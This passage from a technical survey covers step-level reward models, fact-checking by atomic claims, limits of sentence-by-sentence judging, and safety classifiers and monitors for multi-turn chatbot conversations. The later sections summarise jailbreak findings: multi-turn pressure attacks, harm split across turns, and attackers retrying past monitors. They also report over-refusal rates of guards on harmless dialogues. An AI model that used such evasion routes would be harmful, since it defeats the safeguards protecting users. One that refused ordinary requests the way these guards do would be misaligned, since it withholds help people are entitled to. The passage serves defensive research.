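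Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step with the chance of success after it can lead to a worse model. Suppose a problem starts with a 50% chance of success. One solution has chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 after its three steps, and another has 0.3, 0.4 and 1. The failed solution gets the higher total reward, 1.8 against 1.7. Rewarding each step with the change in the chance of success avoids this, because the changes add up to −0.5 for the failed solution and +0.5 for the successful one. This is a reason to reward the differences between Monte Carlo scores, rather than the scores themselves, when training a model.

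### Two methods from 2026

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* learns step scores from outcome labels without sampling any continuations. It treats a solution as a bag of prefixes, and a prefix counts as bad if it contains a mistake. If pₜ is the predicted probability that the prefix ending at step t is bad, the score for the whole solution is

Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

The weighted sum is close to the maximum when α is small and close to the mean when α is large. The maximum fits the idea that one mistake spoils a solution, but when the researchers trained with it, the model soon gave useful scores only to the final prefix. That prefix contains the complete solution, so the model could predict the outcome label from it alone. With the weighted sum, every prefix's score affects the result.

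*The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports an average F1 of 40.2 for its method on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the next best method that learns from outcomes. However, α was chosen by testing 20 values on one of the benchmark's four parts. Without that part, the lead shrinks from 2.1 points to about 1.0, and the next best method scored higher on the two hardest parts. The chosen α was 1, which makes a prefix with a score of 1 count only 2.7 times as much as one with a score of 0, so the result is closer to a mean than to the score of the weakest link.

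The score of 40.2 is almost the same as the Qwen team got from 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, starting from the same language model, but far below the 56.5 from human labels. Part of that gap may come from labelling solutions by their final answer rather than by whether every step is right. In a separate test with another language model, the researchers merged human step labels into one label per solution, and the method then nearly matched a model trained on the step labels. They reported the best result from several values of α, so the method may trail that model by somewhat more than the reported scores show.

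Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, drop the assumption that a mistake spoils everything after it. For each step, their model predicts a break probability aₜ, that the step spoils correct reasoning, and a repair probability bₜ, that it fixes spoiled reasoning. The probability gₜ that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − aₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)bₜ, with g₀ = 1.

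In the train problem, the step with the wrong average might have a break probability of 0.9, which leaves g₁ = 0.1. If the checking step that follows has a repair probability of 0.95 and a break probability of 0.01, g₂ rises to about 0.95. The minimum and the product would keep the solution's score at 0.1 or below. The product rule is the special case in which repairs are impossible, because the formula then reduces to the product of the values 1 − aₜ.

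Human step labels apply to the intermediate values of g and outcome labels to the last one. Because the last value depends on every break and repair before it, training on outcomes also adjusts the predictions for earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of the human-labeled dataset and tested each kind of label separately:

| Labels used in training | Right answers picked | Locating errors (average F1) |
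|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Outcome labels alone were almost enough for picking answers, but locating errors needed both kinds of label. This fits the Qwen team's results, where the labels that were best for one task were worst for the other. However, the outcome labels here were cleaner than those from a plain check of the final answer, because a language model had already filtered out doubtful cases. Setting every repair probability to zero lowered the full method's two scores to 73.6% and 64.5, a fairly small loss. ProcessBench tests only whether a method locates the first error, so it gives no direct credit for recognizing a repair.

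The team also used step scores as rewards for training a language model when all its attempts at a problem had failed. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 59.2% to 65.4% with the combined method and to 63.0% with rewards for final answers only. It fell slightly, to 59.0%, with a process reward model trained on human labels to classify each prefix separately, so step rewards can do worse than outcome rewards even with human labels.

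### Sentences in ordinary answers

Outside mathematics, there is often no final answer to check, and the only label may be a person's preference between two complete responses. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) derives sentence scores from such preferences. A sentence's score is the reward for the text through that sentence minus the reward for the text before it. If every sentence had equal weight, these scores would add up to the reward for the complete response minus the reward for the bare prompt, and the method would be an ordinary reward model. The model therefore also learns a weight for each sentence.

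This improved accuracy by 2.7% over a reward model for complete answers on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. A language model trained with the sentence scores also beat all the baselines when another language model compared their answers. Both tests compare complete answers, so they don't show that the individual sentence scores are right. A reward model can get better at choosing between answers without getting better at finding the bad sentence, as happened with the process reward models.

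*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an existing reward model and divides its score for an answer among the sentences. It replaces each sentence with alternatives and assigns shares of the total based on how the score changes. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits. Training became more stable on several datasets, and the resulting answers remained competitive with those from other methods.

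One argument against making rewards as fine-grained as possible is that a preference between two answers is noisy and applies to the complete text, so dividing it among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. A person can judge a sentence because it usually makes a claim or follows an instruction, but a single token often means nothing by itself.

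## Wholes that are wrong although every part is acceptable

Better step labels and better formulas help only if a bad text contains a bad part, which it usually does. But two true sentences can mislead a reader when they are put together. "He took the medicine. He fell ill." suggests that the medicine made him ill, even if he was already ill and took it for that reason.

### The argument for checking parts

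The case for scoring a text part by part rests on three premises:

1. Cutting the text into parts loses nothing that matters to the verdict.
2. Each part has a correct label when read alone, and a good judge can find it.
3. If the whole text is false or harmful, at least one part is.

If all three hold, a good judge that checks every part will catch every bad text. Each of them has counterexamples.

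The first premise fails when the error is in the connection between two parts. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) mentions a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and only the "because" is wrong, so a method that extracts the facts and drops the connection will find no error.

The second premise fails when it is unclear whom or what a part is about. In the same paper, a language model writes a biography of Dick Hanley that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure of the same name. Each statement is true of some Dick Hanley, but the biography is wrong because it combines two men into one.

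Omissions are a problem for the third premise. "Police questioned the minister on Friday" can be true and still mislead readers who don't learn that she had witnessed a burglary. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) collects news previews that mislead in this way, using the full story as the reference. Reading the whole preview isn't enough to detect the problem, because the preview doesn't contain the missing fact.

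A defender of the third premise can answer that "The medicine made him ill" is an unwritten part of the text, and that this part is false. That is a reasonable use of the word "part", but then the first premise fails, because cutting the text into sentences doesn't produce the implied claim. Someone has to read the sentences together to find it.

### A limit on every formula

Suppose a judge scores each sentence alone, and an aggregation rule turns the scores into a verdict. A short proof shows that no such rule can distinguish "He took the medicine. He fell ill." from "He fell ill. He took the medicine."

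1. Neither sentence is objectionable by itself, so the judge gives both the same acceptable score, say 0.
2. The first text produces the list of scores (0, 0). The reversed text also produces (0, 0).
3. The rule g sees only this list, so both texts get the verdict g(0, 0).
4. One text misleads and the other doesn't, so the verdict is wrong for one of them.

The proof works for any number of parts and any rule, including a neural network trained on lists of scores. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because the scores are already correct. If the two orders are equally common, no rule can be right about more than half of these texts.

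Real scores would differ a little, perhaps 0.01 for the medicine and 0.04 for the illness. A rule that uses the order of the scores could then separate the two texts, but only by counting a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 as a sign of deception. It would therefore also flag every harmless text with the same scores.

The two ways around the limit are to have the judge read several parts together and to give the rule information besides the scores, such as the order in which the events really happened.

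### Checking atomic claims

Many methods for checking the facts in long AI-written answers work part by part. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used version. It splits a text y into atomic facts, which are short statements that each convey one piece of information, and checks each against a trusted source C such as Wikipedia. The score is the share that the source supports:

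FActScore(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) / (number of atomic facts in y).

Min and colleagues had good reasons to use such small units. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Under a single yes-or-no verdict, a biography that is two thirds right would also fail just like one that is a tenth right. When human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

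The FActScore paper states three assumptions: that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Chiang and Lee point out a fourth, unstated assumption, that true claims combine into a true text. The biography of Dick Hanley violates this assumption but still gets a FActScore of 100%.

Their repair, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that fits the group best and checks the whole group against that article alone. Human annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models, all written for names that several people share:

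| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first measure but lower on the second. Llama tended to copy sentences from its sources, so its individual claims were true even when it mixed up the people. The gap between the measures is probably smaller for ordinary names. D-FActScore corrects only for confused identities, so it would still miss the false "because" about Tokyo.

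### True statements rearranged into false stories

Changing only the order of the parts can make the whole misleading. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) describes an overall positive video review of a plant nutrient. A faked version moves the later footage of healthy plants to the beginning, so the product seems to have ruined them.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark of such cases in text, called MontageLie. They started with 637 summaries of literary texts from a dataset called BookSum and 666 recaps of television episodes from another, SummScreen. The source texts average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. The false versions came about as follows:

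1. GPT-4o-mini split a correct summary into a chronological list of events.
2. An algorithm shuffled the list by a chosen amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary one event at a time. Each time, its instructions said that the new event happened after everything already in the text.

In the paper's example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The rearranged story has Amy go out with John first, so that this seems to have provoked the violence.

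The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that end up in reversed order:

D = (reversed pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2), for n events.

The four levels range from "easy" (80–90% of pairs reversed) to "extreme" (5–15%). A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so an easy version reverses 36 to 40 of them and an extreme version reverses 3 to 6. Two people, one of them an author, checked 200 of the false summaries. At every level, the meaning had changed in at least 96% of the summaries, and the events were intact in at least 98%.

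The team then used existing methods to score how well each summary agrees with its source. The figures below give the chance, in percent, that a correct summary scores higher than a false one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50. SummaC is the sentence-by-sentence method of Laban and colleagues, and AlignScore also works by sentences. ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs that a summary shares with its source.

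| Method | Unit it scores | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic fact | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| SummaC, highest scores | Sentence | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| SummaC, learned formula | Sentence | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| ROUGE-2 | Whole text | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
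| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Facts and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same language model scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole summary. But models with fewer than about 4 billion parameters stayed near 50 even when they read whole texts.

Some sentence methods score a little above chance despite the proof, probably because they pick up differences in wording. GPT-4o-mini wrote the false summaries, while the correct ones came from the original datasets. The methods' scores hardly change between the easy and extreme levels, whereas a method that detected the order of events should score higher on heavily shuffled stories. ROUGE-2 is barely affected by the order of events, and its scores are similarly flat. If wording alone accounts for five or six points, the whole-text judges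 detected very little at the extreme level.

DoveScore is the order-aware method of Zheng and colleagues. It separates events from descriptions that hold at any time, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and checks both kinds against the source. Then it sorts the correct events twice, by their order in the source and by their order in the summary, and computes

score = α × E × (1 − D) + (1 − α) × F,

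where E is the share of events that are correct, F is the share of descriptions that are correct, α is the share of all facts that are events, and D is the share of event pairs whose order differs between the two lists. The proof doesn't apply, because D comes from reading the texts and not from the scores of the parts.

DoveScore raised the average by 14.8 points over FActScore and by 8.6 over the best sentence method. It gained only one point over giving the same model the whole text, and at the extreme level it did slightly worse. One reason may be that every pair of events counts equally. Suppose a story has eight events and two descriptions, all true, and only the medicine and the illness have swapped places. One of the 28 pairs is reversed, so the score is 0.8 × 27/28 + 0.2 ≈ 0.97, although the story now implies that the medicine caused the illness.

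The benchmark has some weaknesses. It shuffles events at random, which differs from lying deliberately, and swapping two unrelated events may mislead nobody. Some false summaries probably also contain an untrue "afterwards", so not all their parts are acceptable. The whole-text scores come from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. A stronger model wouldn't fix FActScore's problem, though, because it would only confirm more reliably that the separate facts are true.

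### Writing the context into each part

Developers can keep the parts small and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" in "He was a director" with the person's name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. The paper's own method first uses a language model to identify what would distinguish the person from namesakes, such as a profession, and then tries to add only that.

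| Form of the claim | Average length | Accuracy | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Cautious rewriting | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Free rewriting | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Rewriting recovered part of what splitting had lost, although most false claims still passed. Rewriting also made errors harder to locate. For example, "The album was released in 2018" might become "The compilation album was released in 2018". If the source doesn't confirm that the album was a compilation, the checker rejects the claim even though the date is right. Gunjal and Durrett estimate that such additions affect 1.7% of claims with cautious rewriting and 9.6% with free rewriting. A biography can contain dozens of claims, so at the higher rate each text is likely to have a few misplaced errors.

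The final score also depends heavily on how the software combines splitting and rewriting. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, checked the same biographies from 12 language models in several ways. The average share of supported claims was 33.0% for bare atomic claims. It rose to 61.5% when they added context to each sentence before splitting it and showed the checker that context. The higher figure may not be more accurate, because splitting a sentence after adding context can produce the same background fact many times, and each repeat of a true fact raises the score.

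*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) presents a newer method that is meant to keep a claim's context while still showing which part is wrong. It represents a claim as a core statement with separate qualifiers. For example, France's population of 64.5 million is the core, and "2026" and "excluding overseas departments" are the qualifiers. The checker reads the core and qualifiers together but can mark just one of them as wrong. On 157 biographies, its scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for a method that keeps the qualifiers inside a sentence.

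On short claims with the evidence supplied, however, leaving the claim undivided worked best. The F1 score was 86.2 for the undivided claim and 85.9 for TriQua with one language model, and 87.6 and 83.5 with a smaller one. Rejecting one component rejects the whole claim, so false alarms accumulate as they do when scores are combined by taking the maximum. Liu and colleagues note that splitting might still help when the checker has to search for its own evidence, because a narrower claim makes a more precise query.

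Rewriting can also preserve some relations between parts. The procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists the causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before splitting it, and the one in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) restores relations that splitting has left out. Either should keep the "because" in the sentence about Tokyo, but "He took the medicine. He fell ill." has no such word. The rewriter would have to infer the relation from both sentences, and if it doesn't, the checker never receives the false claim.

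### Why no fixed window is enough

Developers can make the parts larger instead of rewriting them, by having the judge read overlapping windows of k sentences. This is enough for some tasks. *MLRegTest* (2023) explains that in strings of symbols, a forbidden sequence can be found with windows only as long as the sequence.

*Sublinear-Time Language Recognition and Decision by One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* (2019) describes a scanner, a machine without memory that reads k symbols at a time and accepts a text only if every window passes. *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) gives a test for the limits of such a scanner. If it accepts the texts u₁xv₁ and u₂xv₂, which share a middle x of k − 1 symbols, it must also accept u₁xv₂.

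With sentences as the symbols, x could be k − 1 sentences about a patient's diet:

| Note | First sentence | Middle | Last sentence | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | She is allergic to penicillin. | x | Give her paracetamol. | Yes |
| B | She has no allergies. | x | Give her penicillin. | Yes |
| C | She is allergic to penicillin. | x | Give her penicillin. | No |

Note C is k + 1 sentences long, so no window of k sentences contains both the allergy and the prescription. Its first window also occurs in note A and its last in note B. A scanner that accepts the two safe notes therefore accepts the dangerous one. Changing the aggregation rule won't help if all acceptable windows get the same score, because notes A and C then produce identical lists of scores. With wider windows, the failure just takes more sentences about diet.

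Small windows can be enough if each part carries information about what came before. A classical result shows that a window of two symbols can check any pattern that a machine with finite memory can recognize, provided each symbol carries enough extra information. In *From Regular to Strictly Locally Testable Languages*, Crespi Reghizzi and San Pietro (2011) prove that a wider window reduces the extra information needed. If that information only doubles the number of different symbols, the window's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the machine's size.

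In the medical example, attaching "allergic to penicillin" to every later sentence makes the last sentence sufficient by itself. Rewriting claims has much the same effect. But the theorem only proves that suitable notes exist. In an ordinary text, someone must choose which of hundreds of details to carry forward, often before knowing which will matter. That choice is even harder in long conversations and agents' sessions.

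### Finding the fault in a whole text

One objection to judging whole texts is that "this story is misleading" doesn't identify what to correct. The claim is also easy to make and hard to refute. Min and colleagues similarly rejected the label "partially supported" because people may disagree about what it means.

Some evidence supports the objection. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models could often infer how readers would interpret a message but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, especially when the cause was missing or displaced context. Asking for more detail doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, models examining fake videos sometimes wrote long, coherent analyses of logos and subtitles but missed the false story.

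A judge can read the whole text and still answer a narrow question. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta that does this with checklists. For a question about how an everyday object reached its modern form, the checklist has one item for each step and another for whether the required steps are in the right order. An answer whose steps are all correct but out of order fails the item on order, so the verdict identifies the fault. The checklist can also reveal omissions, because it isn't derived from the answer. But people had to verify a checklist for each of the 1,813 questions, which isn't practical for text that nobody has seen in advance.

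The fault in note C lies in the combination of the allergy and the prescription, so asking for the single bad sentence is a mistake with faults like this. Deleting either sentence would remove the visible conflict, but deleting the allergy would leave the patient in just as much danger. A useful verdict has to include both sentences and the reason they conflict.

Software could look for such conflicts by checking every pair of claims, but a biography with 35 claims has 595 pairs, and some conflicts only appear when three claims are read together. It would take less computation to have one judge read the whole text and name the claims that conflict, and a second judge check only those. The second judge could catch false alarms but not conflicts the first missed, and judges miss more as texts get longer.

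## Harm spread over many turns, actions or sessions

In the dangerous medical note, the allergy and the prescription were in the same document. But when people talk to a chatbot or let an AI agent operate a computer, the pieces of a harm can be spread across different messages, screens or chats held weeks apart. Even a very good judge may find nothing wrong if it reads one piece at a time, so developers have started to give judges larger units.

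### A prompt and its reply

The smallest of these units is the exchange, a prompt with its reply. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another that read only replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, because attackers had found prompts and replies that look harmless when read separately. The new classifier checks the prompt, then keeps checking the prompt and reply together as the chatbot writes.

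The team had people try to break each system. An attack counted as serious if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last two systems in the table are cascades, in which a judge that takes little compute runs before a better one.

| System | Serious attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
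| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious attacks per query as the old pair, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 attacks about a quarter of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight attacks in about a million queries, and chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between that rate and the old system's. But the old reply classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so part of the gain may come from size rather than from seeing the prompt.

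The larger unit didn't lead to more refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

For their first exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues reused the classifier they had trained for prompts and gave it the reply as well, without training it specially for exchanges. The mismatch between the training unit and the scoring unit evidently did little damage here, and including both the prompt and the reply probably helped more than an exact match would have.

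The probe had a different mismatch. Each of its training labels covered a whole exchange, but it has to score every token. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same innocent words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on those words. The team therefore weighted the error at each token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can call the innocent opening harmless at almost no cost. Probes trained without the weights and the averaging let the most attacks through.

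### Alike at the first turn, far apart by the fourth

An exchange classifier takes in more text than a prompt filter, but many safety tests still stop after one exchange. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) gave chatbots 466 risky medical questions, then had GPT-4o-mini press for a harmful answer over three more turns. The table gives the share of unsafe answers at each turn.

| Chatbot | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
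|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The difference at the first turn is within the range of chance, but by the fourth turn it is 19-fold. Claude seems to have become suspicious as the pressure continued. It openly named the manipulation in 38.8% of its fourth answers, compared with 0.9% of its first.

The 19-fold gap depends on taking the fourth turn as the unit. Claude's first answer was unsafe in 31.8% of conversations, so at least that share contained an unsafe answer. Even if every GPT-4.1-mini conversation contained one, the gap counted by conversation would be about threefold.

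The result also depends on the attacker. About half of GPT-4o-mini's second messages to GPT-4.1-mini only restated the request. When Claude Sonnet was both attacker and target, unsafe answers rose to 49.4% at the second turn. The later turns of that test are unusable because the attacking Claude increasingly refused to continue, and the software passed its refusals to the target as if a patient had written them.

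Although the study is about conversations, its judge read only the latest message and answer. It could therefore count only answers that look unsafe in their own exchange, and a guard that checks every exchange might catch those. The one-turn test covered too little of the conversation.

One-turn tests can still help rank models by safety, but they can greatly understate how often conversations become unsafe. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran three-turn conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. Across eight models, the unsafe rate at the first turn had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how often a conversation that began safely turned unsafe later. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both gave unsafe first answers about 20% of the time, but they gave an unsafe answer at some point in 58.8% and 74.2% of conversations, respectively. *SafeMT* (2026) also found, in 17 models that handle images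 and text, that attacks succeed more often as harmful dialogues get longer.

Sheoran and Hao also tested a fix, in which a classifier checked each new message together with the earlier conversation and added a warning for the chatbot if it detected a risk. At the fourth turn, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's answers that were unsafe fell from 78.8% to 26.6%. The classifier identified the right kind of risk only 48.5% of the time at that turn, but it rarely missed that a risk was present, and even warnings about the wrong kind seem to have helped.

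The classifier also raised false alarms on 45% of harmless prompts. That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary patients, because the 100 prompts came from a test set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. But each was a single prompt, and nobody measured how often the classifier would raise a false alarm somewhere in a harmless four-turn conversation, which a clinic would need to know. With Claude Sonnet as the classifier, the false-alarm rate on the same prompts was 16%.

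### Harm that no single turn contains

Sometimes each answer is acceptable alone, but the answers together are dangerous. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested 132 harmful aims in two ways, stating the whole aim in one message or pursuing it over a conversation planned in about four steps.

| Chatbot | Harmful result, one message | Harmful result, conversation |
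|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% |

The extra chances to give a harmful response in a conversation explain little of the increase. If Qwen3-4B independently gave a harmful response 0.76% of the time at each of four turns, only about 3% of its conversations would contain one.

Guard models received the full conversation so far but helped less than one might expect. With Llama-3.1-8B, two generations of Llama Guard still left 52% to 61% of the conversations harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard cut this to 30% when it read only the user's side of each new turn, but refusals in harmless conversations rose from 9% to 55%. Access to the full conversation is evidently not enough if a guard hasn't learned to judge conversations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards, because a flag only added a warning to the chatbot's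 instructions and didn't block anything.

Guo and colleagues trained a monitor, TrajSafe, on complete conversations. It can ask what the user wants the answer for, steer towards something safer, or refuse. Half of its reward depended on whether the conversation ended harmlessly, and the other half on whether it left harmless conversations alone and stepped in only once or twice in harmful ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, 9.85% of the harmful conversations remained harmful, and the refusal rate in harmless ones was 11.6%.

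A monitor for conversations also has to decide when to act. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment as the first turn at which delivering the chatbot's answer would give the user enough information to carry out the harm:

t* = min { t : Suff(hₜ₋₁, qₜ, rₜ; g) = 1 }.

Here hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, qₜ the new message, rₜ the answer the chatbot has written but not yet delivered, and g the harmful aim. Suff is 1 if the conversation, message and answer together would be enough for a capable person to achieve g. In the conversation about the school gate, t* is the third exchange, because until then the man didn't know when and where to wait. If the chatbot had declined to give the time and the gate, the same three messages would have had no t*, so a monitor has to read the answers as well as the questions.

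The team built 16,000 dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity, half from an automated attacker and half from harmless users with similar vocabulary, and used them to train a monitor called TurnGate. It learned first from turn labels, then from rewards that penalize stopping too early, stopping a harmless dialogue, and letting the completing answer through. In the results below, "missed" means the monitor let the completing answer through. The last four monitors started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

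| Monitor | Harmless dialogues stopped | Harmful dialogues missed | Stopped too early | Stopped at t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 13.7% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and answers | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked to infer the user's intent | 97.7% | 4.5% | 63.8% | 31.7% |
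| Trained on one label per dialogue | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| Trained on turn labels | 7.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Trained on turn labels, costly errors weighted more | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard 3 let nearly everything through. GPT-OSS-120B missed little because it stopped almost every dialogue, including harmless ones. TurnGate is the best compromise, but it stops too early about as often as it stops on time.

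In Shen and colleagues' results, the monitor trained with one label per dialogue missed 8.9% of harmful dialogues, while the one trained with plain turn labels missed 73.8%. These figures contradict their statement that training on whole-dialogue labels did worse than training on turn labels "across the board". The monitor trained on whole-dialogue labels seems to have learned what a suspicious dialogue looks like but not when to act, so it acted too soon and too often. A filter that flags polite openings because they came from unsafe replies has the same weakness.

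Stopping a dialogue early harms nobody when the user is a real attacker, but an innocent user might have asked the same opening questions. The column for harmless dialogues directly measures part of the harm to innocent users. An operator who trusts that column could reasonably care more about the 16.6% than about stopping exactly at t*.

Attackers who can try again also do much better than these figures indicate. An automated attacker that changed its approach after each block got past TurnGate in 26% of cases when allowed the fewest attempts, and in just under 68% when allowed five times as many.

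### One verdict on the whole conversation

If nobody needs to know the exact turn, a detector can give the conversation a single label. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built one at the security company Zscaler. It works as follows:

1. A small language model reads each turn separately and turns it into a list of numbers that summarizes it.
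2. A second network compares these summaries, taking account of their order and of who is speaking.
3. Where a summary is too coarse, the second network can look back at individual words.

This saves computation because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. Comparing every token with every other in 24 turns of 256 tokens would take about 38 million comparisons in each layer of the network.

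On 14,038 conversations, the detector had a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 92.1%, for an F1 of 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7's F1 was 0.07 lower, and its false-positive rate was twice as high. Replacing the second network with a plain average of the turns made detection significantly worse, as one would expect if some of the evidence lies in how the turns relate to each other.

The detector also truncates its input, keeping only the first 256 tokens of each turn and the last 24 turns. Its training labels cover complete conversations, but Hu and colleagues suggest using it for early warning by scoring the conversation up to each turn. The same shift from complete texts to prefixes caused problems for reward models and guards.

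Some harms that develop over a conversation are still visible in a single turn. *HRGuard* (2026) describes a filter for conversations about manipulating a partner or relative. The filter can act on the latest turn's score, a running total, or both. With the settings tested, all three options triggered in much the same way. For most models the filter first acted at the second turn, so a running total could add little.

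### Distress and dependence in long chats

A long conversation can go wrong even when nobody is attacking the model. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This is partly a failure of the chatbot rather than of a judge, but a test made up of short chats would miss it.

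The same statement gives an example closer to delusion, in which a user who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically says they feel invincible and could drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might take this for play and subtly reinforce it by being curious. Each curious follow-up question may strengthen the belief a little, even though such questions are usually good replies.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI has since reported that an update to GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. The share of replies that met OpenAI's standard on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%.

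In May 2026 the company extended the unit beyond the single chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model writes them only in rare, serious cases, and ChatGPT can take them into account in a later chat in which a request would otherwise look ordinary. The company reports these improvements in safe responses on its own difficult test cases:

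| Risk | Within one long chat | Across several chats |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so an improvement of 50% could mean going from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors matter more here than in ordinary personalization, because a wrong note could make ChatGPT treat someone as a danger to themselves or others in a later conversation about something else.

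The evidence on dependence is weaker still, because it comes from scoring single replies. A comforting reply that is right for one night may, if repeated every night for three months, be part of the reason someone has stopped calling friends. The 97% figure measures how often ChatGPT responds as OpenAI intends, but a person could become dependent on a chatbot even if every reply passes. Measuring dependence would require following people over time and asking about their lives outside the chat, since much of what matters never appears in a transcript.

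### Actions on a computer

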